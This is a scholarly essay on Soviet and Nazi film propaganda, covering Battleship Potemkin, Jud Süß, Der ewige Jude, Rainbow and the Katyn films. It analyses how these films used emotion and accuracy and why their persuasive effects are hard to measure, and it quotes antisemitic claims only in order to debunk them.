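# Emotion, Accuracy and Mass Persuasion: Soviet and Nazi Film Propaganda and the Persuasive Power of AI

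## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both ran their film industries as instruments of the state. The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, had to reach a population that was largely illiterate and spoke many languages, and silent film got around both problems. The Nazis, who took power in Germany in 1933, inherited a large commercial industry and an audience that already went to the cinema regularly. According to a familiar account, the films made under both regimes moved mass audiences through sympathy and hatred, and their accuracy hardly mattered. Researchers now ask whether much the same is true of AI systems that argue with people in conversation or generate video.

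The familiar account makes claims about both technique and truth. It also assumes that the films changed what people thought, which is the hardest part to establish.

### Two state film systems

The Soviet government nationalised film in August 1919 and put it under the People's Commissariat of Enlightenment, which served as the education ministry. According to Brill's *Soviet Cinema Online. Archival Documents from RGALI, 1923-1935*, a department called VFKO ran the industry from 1919, Goskino from 1922 and Sovkino from 1924. Sovkino censored screenplays and held a monopoly on foreign imports, but it was short of money. Under the New Economic Policy, the partial return to markets in the 1920s, the state could not pay for all production and distribution, so its film organisations had to satisfy the Party and also sell tickets. In 1928–29 the authorities decided to end entertainment films and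 make more propaganda, and in 1930 a new agency, Soiuzkino, took over Sovkino's functions.

Soviet newsreel became a large industry only after the experimental decade that film historians remember it for. Raiklin (2019), in *Stalin's Documentary Filmmaking Industry, 1926-1946*, finds a single newsreel series in 1926, with 39 issues that year. A newsreel trust, Soiuzkinokhronika, began work in January 1932. By the mid-1930s it was making hundreds of newsreels and dozens of full-length documentaries a year, with separate series on village life, the armed forces and science, and one for preschool children. Stalin watched many of these and ordered changes. In 1935, after seeing a newsreel of an athletic parade, he repeatedly told an official to remove the word "great" before his name. The studios also made practical films. *The film till now* (1930), a survey of world cinema, mentions Soviet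 films for training engineers and electricians, and others on air defence for the Red Army.

In Germany, Hitler's government set up a Ministry of Public Enlightenment and Propaganda under Joseph Goebbels within weeks of taking office. A Reich Film Chamber followed in July 1933, and from 1934 producers had to submit every script to a Nazi adviser. Ownership changed more slowly. The historian Ulrike Weckel writes in *Audiences of Nazism* that for most of the Third Reich the production companies were private enterprises that had to recover their costs, though the state began buying up the largest through a trust company in 1937. A single holding company, UFI, did not take in the whole industry until 1942. An Open University programme on film propaganda describes Goebbels as an admirer of Soviet cinema who took it as a model.

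An evening at a German cinema consisted of commercials, an educational short (a *Kulturfilm*), a newsreel and a feature. Audiences could choose only the feature. The newsreel became compulsory in late 1938 (Tegel, 2004, *Third Reich newsreels*), and after war broke out the ministry merged the competing newsreels into one, *Die Deutsche Wochenschau*. Of the 1,097 features that German studios made between 1933 and 1945, about one in six was overt propaganda, and most had no explicit politics. The notorious titles are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample of what people watched, and anyone who saw one of them also saw a newsreel with it.

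### Agitation and propaganda

Russian socialists had their own terms for mass persuasion before Soviet cinema existed. Georgi Plekhanov, a founder of Russian Marxism, wrote in 1892 that a propagandist gives many ideas to one person or a few, while an agitator gives one idea, or a few, to a mass of people. Ten years later, in *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin illustrated the distinction with the example of unemployment. The propagandist explains why capitalism produces crises and why society must become socialist to escape them, an argument too long for most listeners to take in fully. The agitator picks a fact everyone already knows, such as the death by starvation of an unemployed worker's family, and uses it to convey the single idea that wealth and poverty are senselessly growing side by side. The agitator tries to provoke indignation and leaves the fuller explanation to the propagandist.

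The historian Richard Taylor quotes both men in *The Bolsheviks, Propaganda and the Cinema* but largely sets their distinction aside. It fits the *agitki*, the short films of the Civil War, which were immediate and narrowly aimed, but not Sergei Eisenstein's *Battleship Potemkin* (1925), where Taylor thinks nobody could separate the agitation from the propaganda. Plekhanov himself ended up defining each term by the other, describing agitation as propaganda under unusual circumstances. Taylor does observe that Soviet cinema drifted from agitation towards propaganda as it became established, but he otherwise uses the English word "propaganda" for both.

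That seems right for the films. Lenin's example is still useful for another reason. His agitator appeals to people's anger with a *true* fact, and it has to be one the audience already accepts. The Bolsheviks often lied in practice, but the theory of agitation doesn't call for lying.

### Feeling, truth and credibility

Emotion and accuracy are separate aspects of a message, although "emotion more than accuracy" makes them sound like two ends of one scale. A message may work by emotional mobilisation, which means moving people to feel or act through sympathy, pride, fear or hatred, or it may work by giving them information and reasons. Informational accuracy is whether the message's factual claims are true. Accurate and inaccurate messages of both kinds exist.

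| | Claims true | Claims false |
|---|---|---|
| **Works mainly by feeling** | Lenin's agitator, speaking about a family that has starved | *Jud Süss* (1940), a Nazi costume drama that stirs hatred of Jews with invented crimes |
| **Works mainly by information** | *Gidrotorf* (1920), a Soviet instructional film on lifting peat with water | The Soviet film of 1944 that blamed Germany for the Katyn massacre |

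Germany and the Soviet Union each made a film about the same graves at Katyn. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot thousands of captured Polish officers and buried many of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. German forces found the graves and announced the discovery in 1943. Tadeusz Wolsza (2019) traces four documentaries about the crime from the following decade. The first two were a German film of the exhumation that blamed the Soviets and a Soviet reply that tried to discredit it.

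The Soviet reply looked like an official inquiry. *The Katyn lie*, from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), describes how the Soviets constructed detailed counter-evidence after retaking the forest in late September 1943. Russian Archives' *The Katyn Tragedy*, a catalogue entry for the Soviet footage of January 1944, lists scenes that include members of an official commission at the graves and the health commissariat's chief forensic expert examining corpses. The bodies and doctors were real, but the Soviet Special Commission (1944) falsely blamed the Germans. Soviet prosecutors later entered its report as an exhibit at Nuremberg.

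Somebody who watched both films in 1944 would have seen much the same thing twice and could not have told from the form of either which one was lying. The German film, *Im Wald von Katyn*, was right in its central accusation but misled by omission. According to Filmportal, a German film database, it ignored every Nazi atrocity, and the propaganda ministry used the massacre to convince conquered Poles that they were better off under German rule than under Soviet rule. The difference between the rows of the table is also a matter of degree, since footage of exhumed bodies both informs and horrifies.

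The table also leaves out perceived credibility: whether the audience believes the claims, true or not. Goebbels seems to have cared about this more than about truth as such. The psychologist Leonard Doob (1950), in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, worked through the minister's surviving diary for 1942–43 and drew from it the rule that credibility alone should decide whether output was true or false. Goebbels preferred the truth where he could use it, because exposure of a lie would cost him belief later on, and he kept his lies for matters nobody could disprove. Sometimes he held back a truth because it would sound like a lie. General Rommel had left Africa before the final defeat there in 1943, but Germans assumed he was still in command, and Goebbels expected them to disbelieve the correction. (These rules are Doob's inferences. He admitted one when at least six scattered passages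 seemed to presuppose it, in a text that Goebbels dictated with future readers in mind.)

The point about credibility shows that the original claim is ambiguous. "Accuracy hardly mattered" might mean that falsehoods did no harm as long as audiences failed to notice them, or that audiences noticed and did not care. The diary fits the first reading and is hard to reconcile with the second, because if Doob read him correctly, Goebbels thought accuracy mattered a good deal whenever someone could check.

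### What "persuasion" may refer to

People who say that a film "worked" can mean quite different things. Spectators may have bought tickets, enjoyed the film, come to believe its factual claims, or changed their attitude towards a leader, a war or an out-group (people whom the film presents as outside the audience's own community). They may also have acted, for example by enlisting, voting or denouncing a neighbour. German evidence gives several reasons not to treat these outcomes as a sequence in which evidence for one is partial evidence for the next.

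Jewish filmgoers show most clearly that people could enjoy a film without believing its message. After the regime barred Jews from ordinary cinemas in 1938, they could safely watch films only at a cinema run by the Jewish cultural league. Weckel reports that the favourites there overlapped with those of the general public. One was *Robert Koch* (1939), a historical melodrama in which some scholars have since found National Socialist and even antisemitic meanings. The Jewish audience presumably liked it for its star and story.

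People also did not always act on their attitudes. In the regime's first years, many Germans, including Party members, kept doing business with Jews because it was profitable, whatever they thought of the propaganda. During the war, a large number of Germans listened illegally to foreign radio, many of them because they thought its news was truthful, but this did not lead to political opposition.

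Propaganda may also confirm a view instead of creating one. Ian Kershaw argued in an influential 1983 article that Nazi propaganda succeeded where it matched values people already held, such as hostility to the Marxist left, and failed almost totally where people firmly disagreed. Most Germans in the late 1930s were afraid of another war, and propaganda did little to change that. Weckel finds such assessments plausible but notes that they aren't based on studies of the media themselves or on research into how audiences received them. Still, if Kershaw is even roughly right, an audience's enthusiasm is poor evidence that a film changed minds, because some of the people cheering already agreed with it. Sustaining an existing view would also count as an effect, but we can't tell from applause whether the view would have faded without the film.

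### Why effects need a comparison

In March 1933 Goebbels told representatives of the press, radio and film that their job was to win over the 48 percent of voters who had not backed the new government. That November the Nazi Party took 92 percent of the vote on a turnout of 96 percent, but the ballot carried only one list, so the result does not show that the media had won those voters over. Even setting that aside, Weckel argues, crediting the rise in approval to vigorous media activity confuses correlation with causation, because much else happened in Germany between March and November.

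What one would need to know is what the same people would have thought had they never met the propaganda. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers substitute a control group, people as similar as possible who did not receive the message. The persuasive effect is then the average difference:

*persuasive effect = average outcome among the exposed − average outcome among the unexposed*

In an invented example, 60 percent of a film's viewers support a war, as do 57 percent of comparable people who never saw it. The film raised support by 3 percentage points, not 60. If support among the non-viewers were also 60 percent, the film would have had no measurable effect on support, even if its audiences applauded.

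The main difficulty is finding comparable groups of viewers and non-viewers. German filmgoers were younger and more urban than the population as a whole, and those who chose a political film over a musical probably differed in their politics too. Any gap between viewers and non-viewers might therefore have existed before they saw the film. Experimenters address this problem by deciding at random who sees which film, but historians cannot. Historians studying a dictatorship face two further obstacles.

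One difficulty is monopoly, which leaves hardly anybody unexposed to propaganda. A Hamburg resident who never went to the cinema would still have met the regime's themes in the newspaper, because by 1938–39 almost every household in the city took one of three papers that followed the ministry's line. Comparing filmgoers with everyone else could therefore show at most what film added to the rest of the propaganda. It could not show the effect of the propaganda as a whole, or separate that effect from those of the jobs and military victories that came at the same time.

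The other obstacle is terror, which distorts the evidence of what people thought. David Welch points out in *Manufacturing a Consensus* (1993) that Nazi Germany had no public opinion surveys, and that what people said aloud did not necessarily match what they felt, least of all when they disliked the regime. Such fear makes propaganda look more effective than it was. If viewers and non-viewers hid their opinions to the same degree, comparing them would cancel out some of the distortion, but nobody can now check whether they did. Secret reports on public mood by the SS security service, the *Sicherheitsdienst* (SD), fill part of the gap, but they have problems of their own. Tegel relays one researcher's discovery that an SD report on *Jud Süss* originally recorded anti-Jewish comments from the audience, which had become "demonstrations" by the time Berlin circulated it. Goebbels himself distrusted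 such material. He dismissed an SD statistical inquiry modelled on a Gallup poll on the ground that people who make such studies always have a purpose in mind.

Because so little could be measured, the belief that the propaganda was irresistible relied heavily on people with an interest in saying so. Goebbels wanted credit for it, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wanted an excuse. Speer told the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946 that radio and loudspeakers had deprived eighty million people of independent thought. In the 1950s, theorists of totalitarianism applied the idea to both regimes, when, as Weckel notes, there was almost no empirical research on Nazi Germany and none on the Soviet Union.

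The monopoly had gaps, which historians can use to study the effect of propaganda. Only about a quarter of German households owned a radio in 1933, and about 65 percent did in 1941. Comparing owners with non-owners would not isolate the effect, because most owners came from the urban middle classes, many manual workers could not afford a set, and the two groups had voted differently long before Goebbels's ministry existed. A better comparison uses places where exposure differed for reasons unrelated to people's politics, such as hills that blocked a transmitter's signal. In these natural experiments, historians can compare people who were exposed with people who were not, almost as if exposure had been assigned at random.

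## What film makers and ministers intended, and how they built the films

The people who made these films were often very confident in their theories about how film affects an audience, but they had no control groups to test them. They also disagreed about accuracy. Eisenstein said little about it, his rival Dziga Vertov wanted to base all of cinema on it, and Goebbels wanted only as much as he needed to be believed.

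### Shocks and reflexes

Soviet directors of the 1920s gave most of the credit for film's power to editing, which they called montage. Their favourite demonstration came from Lev Kuleshov, who ran a workshop at the state film school in Moscow. Around 1920 he took a shot of the actor Ivan Mozzhukhin with a neutral expression and joined it to other images, among them a bowl of soup and a coffin. Viewers reportedly praised Mozzhukhin's acting, saying he looked hungry with the soup and grief-stricken with the coffin. His face was identical each time, so they must have supplied the feeling themselves from the neighbouring shot, a phenomenon known as the Kuleshov effect.

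Kuleshov's experiment is weak. The footage is lost, Kuleshov and his pupil Vsevolod Pudovkin described the shots differently, and researchers who later restaged it got mixed results. But it gave directors the working principle that viewers interpret a shot by the shots around it. This means a sequence can tell viewers something that never happened, such as that a man stood looking at a coffin, even when every shot in it is a genuine record.

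Eisenstein came to film from the theatre of the Proletkult, an organisation for proletarian culture, where he worked from 1920 to 1924. Biggart and Bulgakowa (2016), in *Eisenstein in the Proletkult*, trace his first theory to those years. He borrowed the word "attraction", which could also mean a circus act, and in 1923 defined it as any aggressive element of a performance, "mathematically calculated to produce specific emotional shocks" in the spectator. In a montage of attractions, the order of these shocks mattered, because the spectator could grasp the ideological conclusion only through them.

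A year later Eisenstein extended the theory to film and restated it in the language of reflexes, which he took from the physiologists Ivan Pavlov and Vladimir Bekhterev. On this theory, a director can attach an unconditioned, or unlearned, reflex to a chosen subject by repeatedly pairing the subject with images that trigger the reflex. If a film showed soldiers shooting strikers alongside something that makes people recoil, the audience would come to recoil from the soldiers. Eisenstein concluded that all cinema should be agitational.

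The theory applies equally to true and false images. In *The Method of Making Workers Films*, Eisenstein (1925) defined a film's "content" as its socially useful effect on the audience's emotions. He imagined the director assigning percentages of the material to different effects, such as holding attention or provoking anger. He objected to stimuli that lead viewers away from concrete reality, such as those in the German horror film *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari*, but he did not ask whether the events on screen had to have happened.

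In the same article, Eisenstein admits a failure. His first feature, *Strike*, cuts between troops massacring workers and a butcher killing a bull. The scene was so bloody that the Crimean censor removed it, yet it did not move working-class audiences. He reasoned that workers associated a steer's blood with the processing plant next to the slaughterhouse, and that peasants, who killed their own cattle, would not have flinched either. He kept his theory but added the condition that a stimulus works only on an audience of the right class, and preferably of a single trade, since metalworkers and textile workers reacted at different points in the same show.

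Eisenstein's concession was bigger than he made it sound. A response that varies with the viewer's job is hardly a reflex, and a director can't calculate the effect of showing blood without already knowing what the audience associates with it. In June 1926, when he was famous for *Potemkin*, Eisenstein was still telling a Berlin newspaper that a film's effect must be calculated and analysed in advance.

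### Vertov's fists of facts

Vertov made newsreels and wanted to abolish acted films. In slogans collected in *The Factory of Facts and Other Writings*, he called film drama the opium of the people and the script a fairy tale. In 1926 he proposed that the state bring newsreels, scientific films and all other unacted cinema together in a "factory of facts", separate from Eisenstein's "factory of attractions". He thought Eisenstein's *Strike* and *Potemkin* had created a stir by copying the outward manner of his films and adding actors.

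Vertov wanted to agitate with facts and make "fists" out of them, rather than report them neutrally. He compared the camera's work to that of agents of the GPU, the Soviet secret police, who go out with an assignment to bring a particular affair to light. He saw editing as the organisation of the visible world, and thought it started before filming, when an observer with an assigned theme decided what to notice.

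In his 1923 proposal for the film *Kino-Glaz*, Vertov wrote that the camera would trace bread and other goods back to their origins. Each worker would then see from evidence that workers had made all these things and that the things therefore belonged to them. Footage can show a baker making bread, but the claim that workers ought to own what they make is a Marxist argument, which people may accept or reject. Vertov wanted to give that argument the authority of footage.

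Vertov and Eisenstein disagreed about staging but shared a purpose. Vertov's rule against actors would have kept much invention off the screen, but it offers much less protection against a misleading selection of real shots. German film makers later advertised their own work in very similar terms, as life caught unawares.

### Hitler and Goebbels on truth

The Nazi passages that people usually quote come from Hitler (1926), who wrote in *Mein Kampf* that propaganda must aim at the emotions and "only to a very limited degree" at the intellect. He claimed that the masses understand little and forget quickly, so the propagandist should pick a very few points and repeat them as slogans. He thought Germany should have blamed its enemies entirely for the First World War, even if that had been untrue. Weckel, in *Media and Their Users in Nazi Germany*, points out that these ideas matched the mass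 psychology fashionable in the 1920s. She also wonders what Hitler's admirers made of them, since they belonged to the masses he was describing.

In the same chapter, however, Hitler criticizes German and Austrian comic papers for making the enemy look ridiculous during the war. By his account, German soldiers found that the enemy fought hard, felt swindled by their own side's propaganda and lost heart. The British and Americans had told their troops to expect barbarians, and the warning seemed honest once those troops came under fire from German weapons. Hitler admired the British portrayal even though he considered it unfair. Accuracy mattered to him where the audience would see for itself, and every soldier at the front would find out that the comic papers had lied.

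Goebbels's intentions are harder to establish because he said so much. Weckel describes him as a pragmatist who wrote whatever he thought would work or would please Hitler, so historians can find a phrase of his to support almost any theory of Nazi propaganda. He said that no part of public life could escape propaganda, that it worked best in small, unnoticed doses, and that the main thing was not to be boring. Deligiannis, in *Emotional strategies in Nazi propaganda films*, quotes another favourite, about learning which string to pluck in the harp of a person's soul, an image that would justify nearly any film.

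Goebbels wavered about films. In a speech to the film industry in March 1933, he held up *Potemkin* as a model and said it could turn anyone without firm convictions into a Bolshevik. That year German companies rushed out films about Nazi storm troopers to please the new government. Much of the audience disliked them, and Goebbels then dismissed the use of marching columns and Party slogans. According to Weckel, he often revised his opinion of a film after hearing Hitler's and never had a clear idea of what kind of feature he wanted.

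Goebbels's wartime diary is a better guide, since it records decisions as well as phrases. As Doob reads it, Goebbels gave features and newsreels different jobs. A feature should have an absorbing plot that builds and releases tension, and influence people more through its general atmosphere than particular passages. Newsreels supplied "proof". Goebbels thought people believed pictures more readily than words, and he manipulated the pictures himself.

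Goebbels was wary of lying to Germans, who he thought had become more sophisticated since 1914 and could read between the lines. His credibility rule did allow lies that could not be checked. In 1943 he had Italians told that the British and Americans would conscript every man of military age, a prediction nobody could refute in time. He wanted the men to flee the areas the Allies were occupying, so that Germany could ship them north as labourers. He also wanted each campaign to have some factual basis, however slight, but in practice anything that looked like a document could provide it. When German journalists failed to collect enough material for an antisemitic campaign that year, *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* could fill the gap, although *The Times* of London had exposed the book as a forgery in 1921.

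Nazi officials praised truth in their own trade press too. Hadamovsky (1935), in *Three Principles of Propaganda*, told Party propagandists that only truthfulness wins the people's confidence. He based this on a remark by Goebbels that there is only one truth, so either we are lying or everyone else is, and inferred that propagandists must believe their message. A convinced antisemite could meet this standard while spreading falsehoods, because it requires sincerity but not accuracy.

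### *Battleship Potemkin*

Eisenstein made *Potemkin* to mark the twentieth anniversary of the failed revolution of 1905. In June of that year, sailors of the Black Sea fleet mutinied after their officers tried to make them eat maggoty meat. The film follows the sailors from the dispute over the meat to a firing squad's refusal to shoot, the uprising, and the death of its leader, Vakulinchuk. The people of Odessa mourn over his body, troops massacre them, and the ship escapes through a squadron sent to stop it.

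The massacre takes place on the great staircase above the harbour. Townspeople are waving happily to the ship when a line of soldiers appears at the top and starts down, firing. Eisenstein cuts between the soldiers' boots and rifles, moving in step, and single faces in the crowd. A small boy falls and the fleeing people trample him. His mother picks him up and carries him back up the steps towards the soldiers, who shoot her. Another mother is shot and slumps against her baby's pram, pushing it over the edge, and it bounces down the stairs among the bodies. The scene lasts far longer than it would take to run down the steps.

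Eisenstein directs sympathy toward people who could not threaten anyone. He barely shows the soldiers' faces, so viewers have nobody on that side to understand or excuse. Elsewhere he directs hatred at the officers, a priest and the ship's doctor, who inspects the maggots in the meat through his pince-nez and passes it as fit to eat. Eisenstein defines the hated group by class and rank, and he makes this explicit in a scene where a smirking, well-dressed man in the mourning crowd calls for an attack on the Jews and the people around him turn on him.

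The mutiny, the bad meat, Vakulinchuk's death and the public mourning in *Battleship Potemkin* all happened, but the massacre on the steps did not, at least as the film stages it. Troops killed hundreds of people in Odessa that night, by some estimates more than a thousand, mostly around the port, where crowds had been looting and warehouses were burning. Eisenstein moved the killings to a more dramatic place, set them in daylight and left out the disorder that came before them. He also ended the story soon after the squadron declined to fire on the ship. The squadron did hold its fire, but within days the crew ran short of supplies and surrendered in Romania.

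A viewer can correctly conclude from the film that the tsar's troops shot large numbers of civilians in Odessa. The changes matter more if the viewer also concludes that the crowd was peaceful and the shooting unprovoked. That idea is much more doubtful, and it gives the sequence much of its force. *Potemkin* is still fairly close to what Lenin asked of an agitator, which was to start from a real injustice and work on the anger it causes.

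### *Jud Süß*

Germans' mixed reaction to the Nazi pogrom of November 1938 annoyed Hitler, and Goebbels responded by ordering each film studio to produce an antisemitic film. Hitler preferred open propaganda, while Goebbels preferred to put the message inside a good story with stars. *Jud Süß*, which Veit Harlan directed in 1940, took Goebbels's approach. According to the online archive German History in Documents and Images, Goebbels commissioned the film in 1939 and supervised its production himself.

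The story is a melodrama. Joseph Süß Oppenheimer, a Jewish financier from Frankfurt, wants to enter Württemberg, which bars Jews. He cuts his hair, shaves his beard, puts on Christian clothes and gets into the capital in the carriage of a trusting young woman, Dorothea Sturm. He lends the spendthrift duke money and takes the right to levy tolls as payment. Prices rise, and when a ruined blacksmith attacks Süß's coach, Süß has him hanged. He persuades the duke to admit other Jews, whom Harlan shows as a dirty crowd streaming into the city, and then plots to make the duke an absolute ruler with hired troops and Jewish money. Dorothea marries another man, Faber. Süß has Faber arrested and rapes Dorothea when she begs for her husband's release. She drowns herself. The citizens rise, the duke dies of a heart attack, and a court hangs Süß for having had sex with a Christian woman. The remaining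 Jews have three days to leave, and a bystander hopes that other states will never forget the lesson.

Each step gives the audience a new victim and another reason to hate, and Dorothea's death turns a complaint about taxes into a demand for blood. The casting adds to this, because Werner Krauss plays the rabbi, Süß's secretary and another Jewish character, as if they were all versions of the same person. The eighteenth-century verdict applies a rule from the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which made sex between Jews and "Aryans" a crime.

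An opening title states that the events rest on historical facts, and some do. Oppenheimer was a real person who financed Duke Karl Alexander, ran monopolies on salt, leather and tobacco, and made enemies doing so. After the duke's sudden death in 1737, the authorities tried Oppenheimer on charges including treason and embezzlement. The heavily publicised trial produced no proof, and he refused to try to save himself by converting to Christianity. They hanged him in February 1738. Dorothea, her rape and her suicide are inventions. A viewer could have looked up the true parts in an encyclopedia, but the emotional case against Oppenheimer rests on the invented ones. This fits Goebbels's rule about lies nobody can check, although nothing proves that he or Harlan divided the material that way on purpose.

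Stevens argues in *I abject*, an essay for the British Film Institute, that *Jud Süß* is emotionally "entirely committed to Süß", although the plot makes him the villain. When Süß asks Faber to recommend somewhere to stay, Faber replies coldly that Stuttgart has no hostels for Jews, and a close-up suggests that the remark hurts. Süß has passion and energy, while the young couple are dull and the duke is already greedy and lecherous before Süß arrives. The camera repeatedly takes Süß's point of view, including at the end, when it pulls back from Faber's satisfied face as the cage carries Süß up to his death. As snow falls and Süß begs for his life, Stevens feels something closer to mourning than to justice.

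The details are well observed, but "entirely" goes too far, and "partly" is easier to defend. The film spends a lot of time on the blacksmith, on Faber under torture and on Dorothea in the water, and it would make little sense if viewers weren't meant to care about them. Süß was defiant in Harlan's first version of the ending. Goebbels wanted him to look contemptible and intervened to have him humbled, which is why the film includes the pleading that strikes Stevens as pitiful.

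Sympathy for the villain did not necessarily weaken the propaganda, either. The plot depends on Süß being charming enough to fool a duke, and viewers who enjoyed his company may have found the film's warning about charming Jews more convincing. Or they may just have felt sorry for him, and we can't tell which from the film alone.

### *Der ewige Jude*

*Der ewige Jude* ("The Eternal Jew") opened in November 1940, two months after *Jud Süß*, and drew a far smaller audience. It has no plot or hero. Its director, Fritz Hippler, worked in the propaganda ministry's film department. Deligiannis quotes a slightly longer version of Hippler's 1937 statement that film affects "not the intellect, but principally the emotions and the visual sense". Yet Hippler filled the film with maps, percentages and supposed documents, which suggests that he valued the look of information for its effect on people's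 feelings.

The film opens with a written promise of genuine footage of Jews as they really are, before they put on the mask of the civilised European. Hippler told the Nazi press that his crews had filmed people without prejudice, as they lived. In fact, the crews had gone into Łódź, Warsaw, Kraków and Lublin in autumn 1939, weeks after the German invasion, and picked out people who looked poor and dirty. The narration presents conditions under a brutal occupation as the way Jews choose to live. For the scenes of worship, the Germans assembled a congregation and ordered a full service. The man reading from the Torah began by saying on camera that it was Tuesday. Jews do not customarily read from the Torah on a Tuesday, so anyone who knew the religion could tell that the service was fake, but the film's intended audience did not know enough to notice.

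The film uses animated maps to trace Jewish migration across the world. It also cuts between rats pouring out of a sewer and a crowded Jewish street, while the narrator says that rats spread disease and claims that Jews are their human equivalent. This sequence relies on the Kuleshov principle, since viewers connect the two shots only because the edit joins them. Later, four bearded men in traditional dress reappear shaved and in business suits. Süß adopts the same disguise, but here the film presents it as typical of Jews in general.

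The film's narrator says that 52 of every hundred doctors and 49 of every hundred lawyers in Berlin were Jewish. Across Germany in 1933, the shares were about 11 percent and 16 percent. The national figures do not by themselves disprove the Berlin ones, since a large part of the Jewish population lived there, but choosing Berlin makes the shares look several times larger than they were nationally. Other figures, such as the claims that Jews made up 82 percent of international criminal gangs and 98 percent of the traffic in prostitution, have no visible source but would have sounded just as official to a cinema audience.

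Hippler also presented fiction as evidence. In *The House of Rothschild*, a sympathetic Hollywood film, the family hides its wealth from a corrupt tax collector, and Hippler used the scene as an example of Jewish dishonesty. He used Peter Lorre's speech as the child murderer in Fritz Lang's thriller *M* to illustrate a supposed Jewish taste for depravity. He also listed Charlie Chaplin, who was not Jewish, among Jewish performers.

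Near the end, after a warning to sensitive viewers, the film shows a long sequence of cattle and sheep bleeding to death under kosher slaughter. It invites sympathy for the animals but for hardly any individual person, and it presents the German public as the collective victim. It closes with Hitler's speech of January 1939, in which he threatened that a new world war would mean the annihilation of the Jews of Europe, and with storm troopers on parade. Hippler was counting on the slaughter scenes to cause disgust, but as with the bull in Eisenstein's *Strike*, the reaction depended on who was watching, because farmers and butchers had seen animals die before.

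*Der ewige Jude* is a pseudo-documentary that presents staged and selected material as a factual record. Its makers lied about nearly everything that mattered, but they went to considerable trouble to make the film look accurate, so it would be a poor example of propaganda that ignored accuracy.

### *Rainbow*

Soviet film makers turned to hatred of a national enemy after Germany invaded in June 1941. Mark Donskoy's *Rainbow* (1944), based on a novel by Wanda Wasilewska, is set in a Ukrainian village under German occupation. Olena, a pregnant partisan, has come home to give birth. The Germans arrest her and drive her barefoot and barely clothed through the snow. They shoot a boy who tries to bring her bread, and his family buries him under the floor of their house to hide the body from the Germans. Olena gives birth in captivity. The German commander threatens the baby to make her betray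 her comrades, kills it when she refuses, and then has her killed.

The film invites sympathy only for the villagers, above all the mothers. It directs hatred at the Germans and at a local woman, a Red Army officer's wife who has become the German commander's mistress. Her husband shoots her when he returns with the liberating troops. When the village women advance on a group of German prisoners, one of them stops the others because she thinks a quick death would be too easy and wants the men to live to face judgement.

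Olena and her village are fictional, though Soviet accounts identify her with a real partisan, Aleksandra Dreiman, whom the Germans killed in 1941. The general charge in Donskoy's film is true, since German forces murdered civilians in occupied Ukraine on an enormous scale. The film misleads mostly by omission. Its almost united village represents a population that had lived through a famine of Stalin's making less than ten years earlier, and the Germans' campaign to kill every Jew they could find has no real place in the story. Donskoy showed a massacre of Jews in his next film, *The Unvanquished* (1945).

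*Rainbow* and *Jud Süß* have similar plots. In each, a powerful outsider torments a defenceless woman, she dies, and her community gets retribution. *Rainbow* accuses an occupying army of crimes it was committing at the time, while the scriptwriters of *Jud Süß* made up the crimes it attributes to a persecuted minority. As with the two Katyn films, viewers who knew only what was on the screen could not have told which accusations were true. But Ukrainian villagers in 1944 or their neighbours had seen the kinds of things *Rainbow* showed, so for them the film was close to the propaganda Hitler envied, which the audience's own experience seems to confirm.

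### Why the plans are not evidence of effects

Historians in the first decades after the war relied heavily on statements like those of Hitler and Goebbels. Weckel objects that this gave the two men the reputation for mass persuasion they had dreamt of. She argues that evidence of their desire for irresistible influence is not evidence that they achieved it, and that the ministry's ambitions for film do not show that film had such power. In his diary, Goebbels took a hostile reply from the Soviet news agency as proof that his articles were working. Doob took the diary seriously as a record of strategy but left aside the question of the propaganda's effects.

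The Nazis' faith in propaganda also rested on a false account of the First World War. They believed the legend that Germany had not lost on the battlefield, and part of their version was that superior Allied propaganda had broken the will of the German home front. Because they explained a military defeat this way, they were bound to overrate what a propaganda ministry could do.

Weckel's objection applies to critics as well as ministers. A critic who calls the runaway pram irresistible, or who finds pity for Süß in a camera movement, is inferring the audience's response from the film alone. Eisenstein had worked out how the slaughterhouse scene in *Strike* would affect people, but he learned from an audience of workers that he was wrong.

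## What ticket sales show

Ticket sales are better evidence than the plans of directors and ministers because they record what audiences did. Most people who saw these films paid to see them and could have chosen another film or stayed at home, so sales are good evidence of what people wanted to watch. They are not good evidence of what people believed afterwards, and the sales figures for the Soviet Union in the 1920s are partly guesswork.

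### Counting Soviet audiences

Attendance figures for Soviet films of the 1920s are scarce. Fedorov, in *Soviet box office films of the 1920s*, describes searching for years for *Battleship Potemkin*'s attendance before finding it in a report to the Party's first national conference on cinema, printed in 1929. Of the three films the report covers, *Potemkin* had 2.1 million viewers in its first year, the adventure film *Miss Mend* had 7.96 million, and *Bed and Sofa*, about a wife, a husband and a lodger in one Moscow room, had 1.26 million.

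Fedorov also had a table from Sovkino, the state distributor, with receipts for about ninety Soviet films but no attendance. Only *Bed and Sofa* appears in both sources. It took 116,100 rubles, or about 9.2 kopecks per viewer, and Fedorov applied that ratio to the rest:

*estimated viewers = receipts in rubles ÷ 0.092*

Eisenstein's *October* took 168,900 rubles, for example, which gives about 1.8 million viewers.

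An adult ticket cost between 25 kopecks and 2 rubles, so 9 kopecks can't have been the price of a seat. Sovkino's table covers rental income, so the 9 kopecks were presumably the distributor's share per viewer. The method works only if that share was about the same for every film. A film that played mainly in expensive city cinemas would have earned more per viewer, and the formula would overestimate its audience. The formula is calibrated on only one film, so nobody can check how large such errors are. Films from late 1928 also had less time to earn money before Sovkino drew up the table. The estimates can probably separate a film with 4 million viewers from one with 1 million, but they can't settle the order of films ranked a few places apart.

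| Film | Kind of film | Viewers (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Miss Mend* (1926) | Adventure serial | 8.0 | Conference report |
| *The Poet and the Tsar* (1927) | Costume drama about Pushkin | 4.7 | Estimated from receipts |
| *The Bear's Wedding* (1926) | Gothic melodrama | 4.0 | Earlier film historians |
| *Battleship Potemkin* (1926) | Revolutionary drama | 2.1 | Conference report |
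| *October* (1928) | Revolutionary drama | 1.8 | Estimated from receipts |
| *Bed and Sofa* (1927) | Domestic melodrama | 1.26 | Conference report |
| *The End of St. Petersburg* (1927) | Revolutionary drama | 1.1 | Estimated from receipts |

*Miss Mend* seems to have drawn almost four times as many people as *Potemkin*, but Fedorov could not tell whether the figure covers one part of the three-part serial or all of it. If the conference report added the three audiences together, each part averaged about 2.65 million, still more than *Potemkin* but not by much. *The Bear's Wedding*, in which a count with the nature of a bear kills his bride, drew about twice *Potemkin*'s audience.

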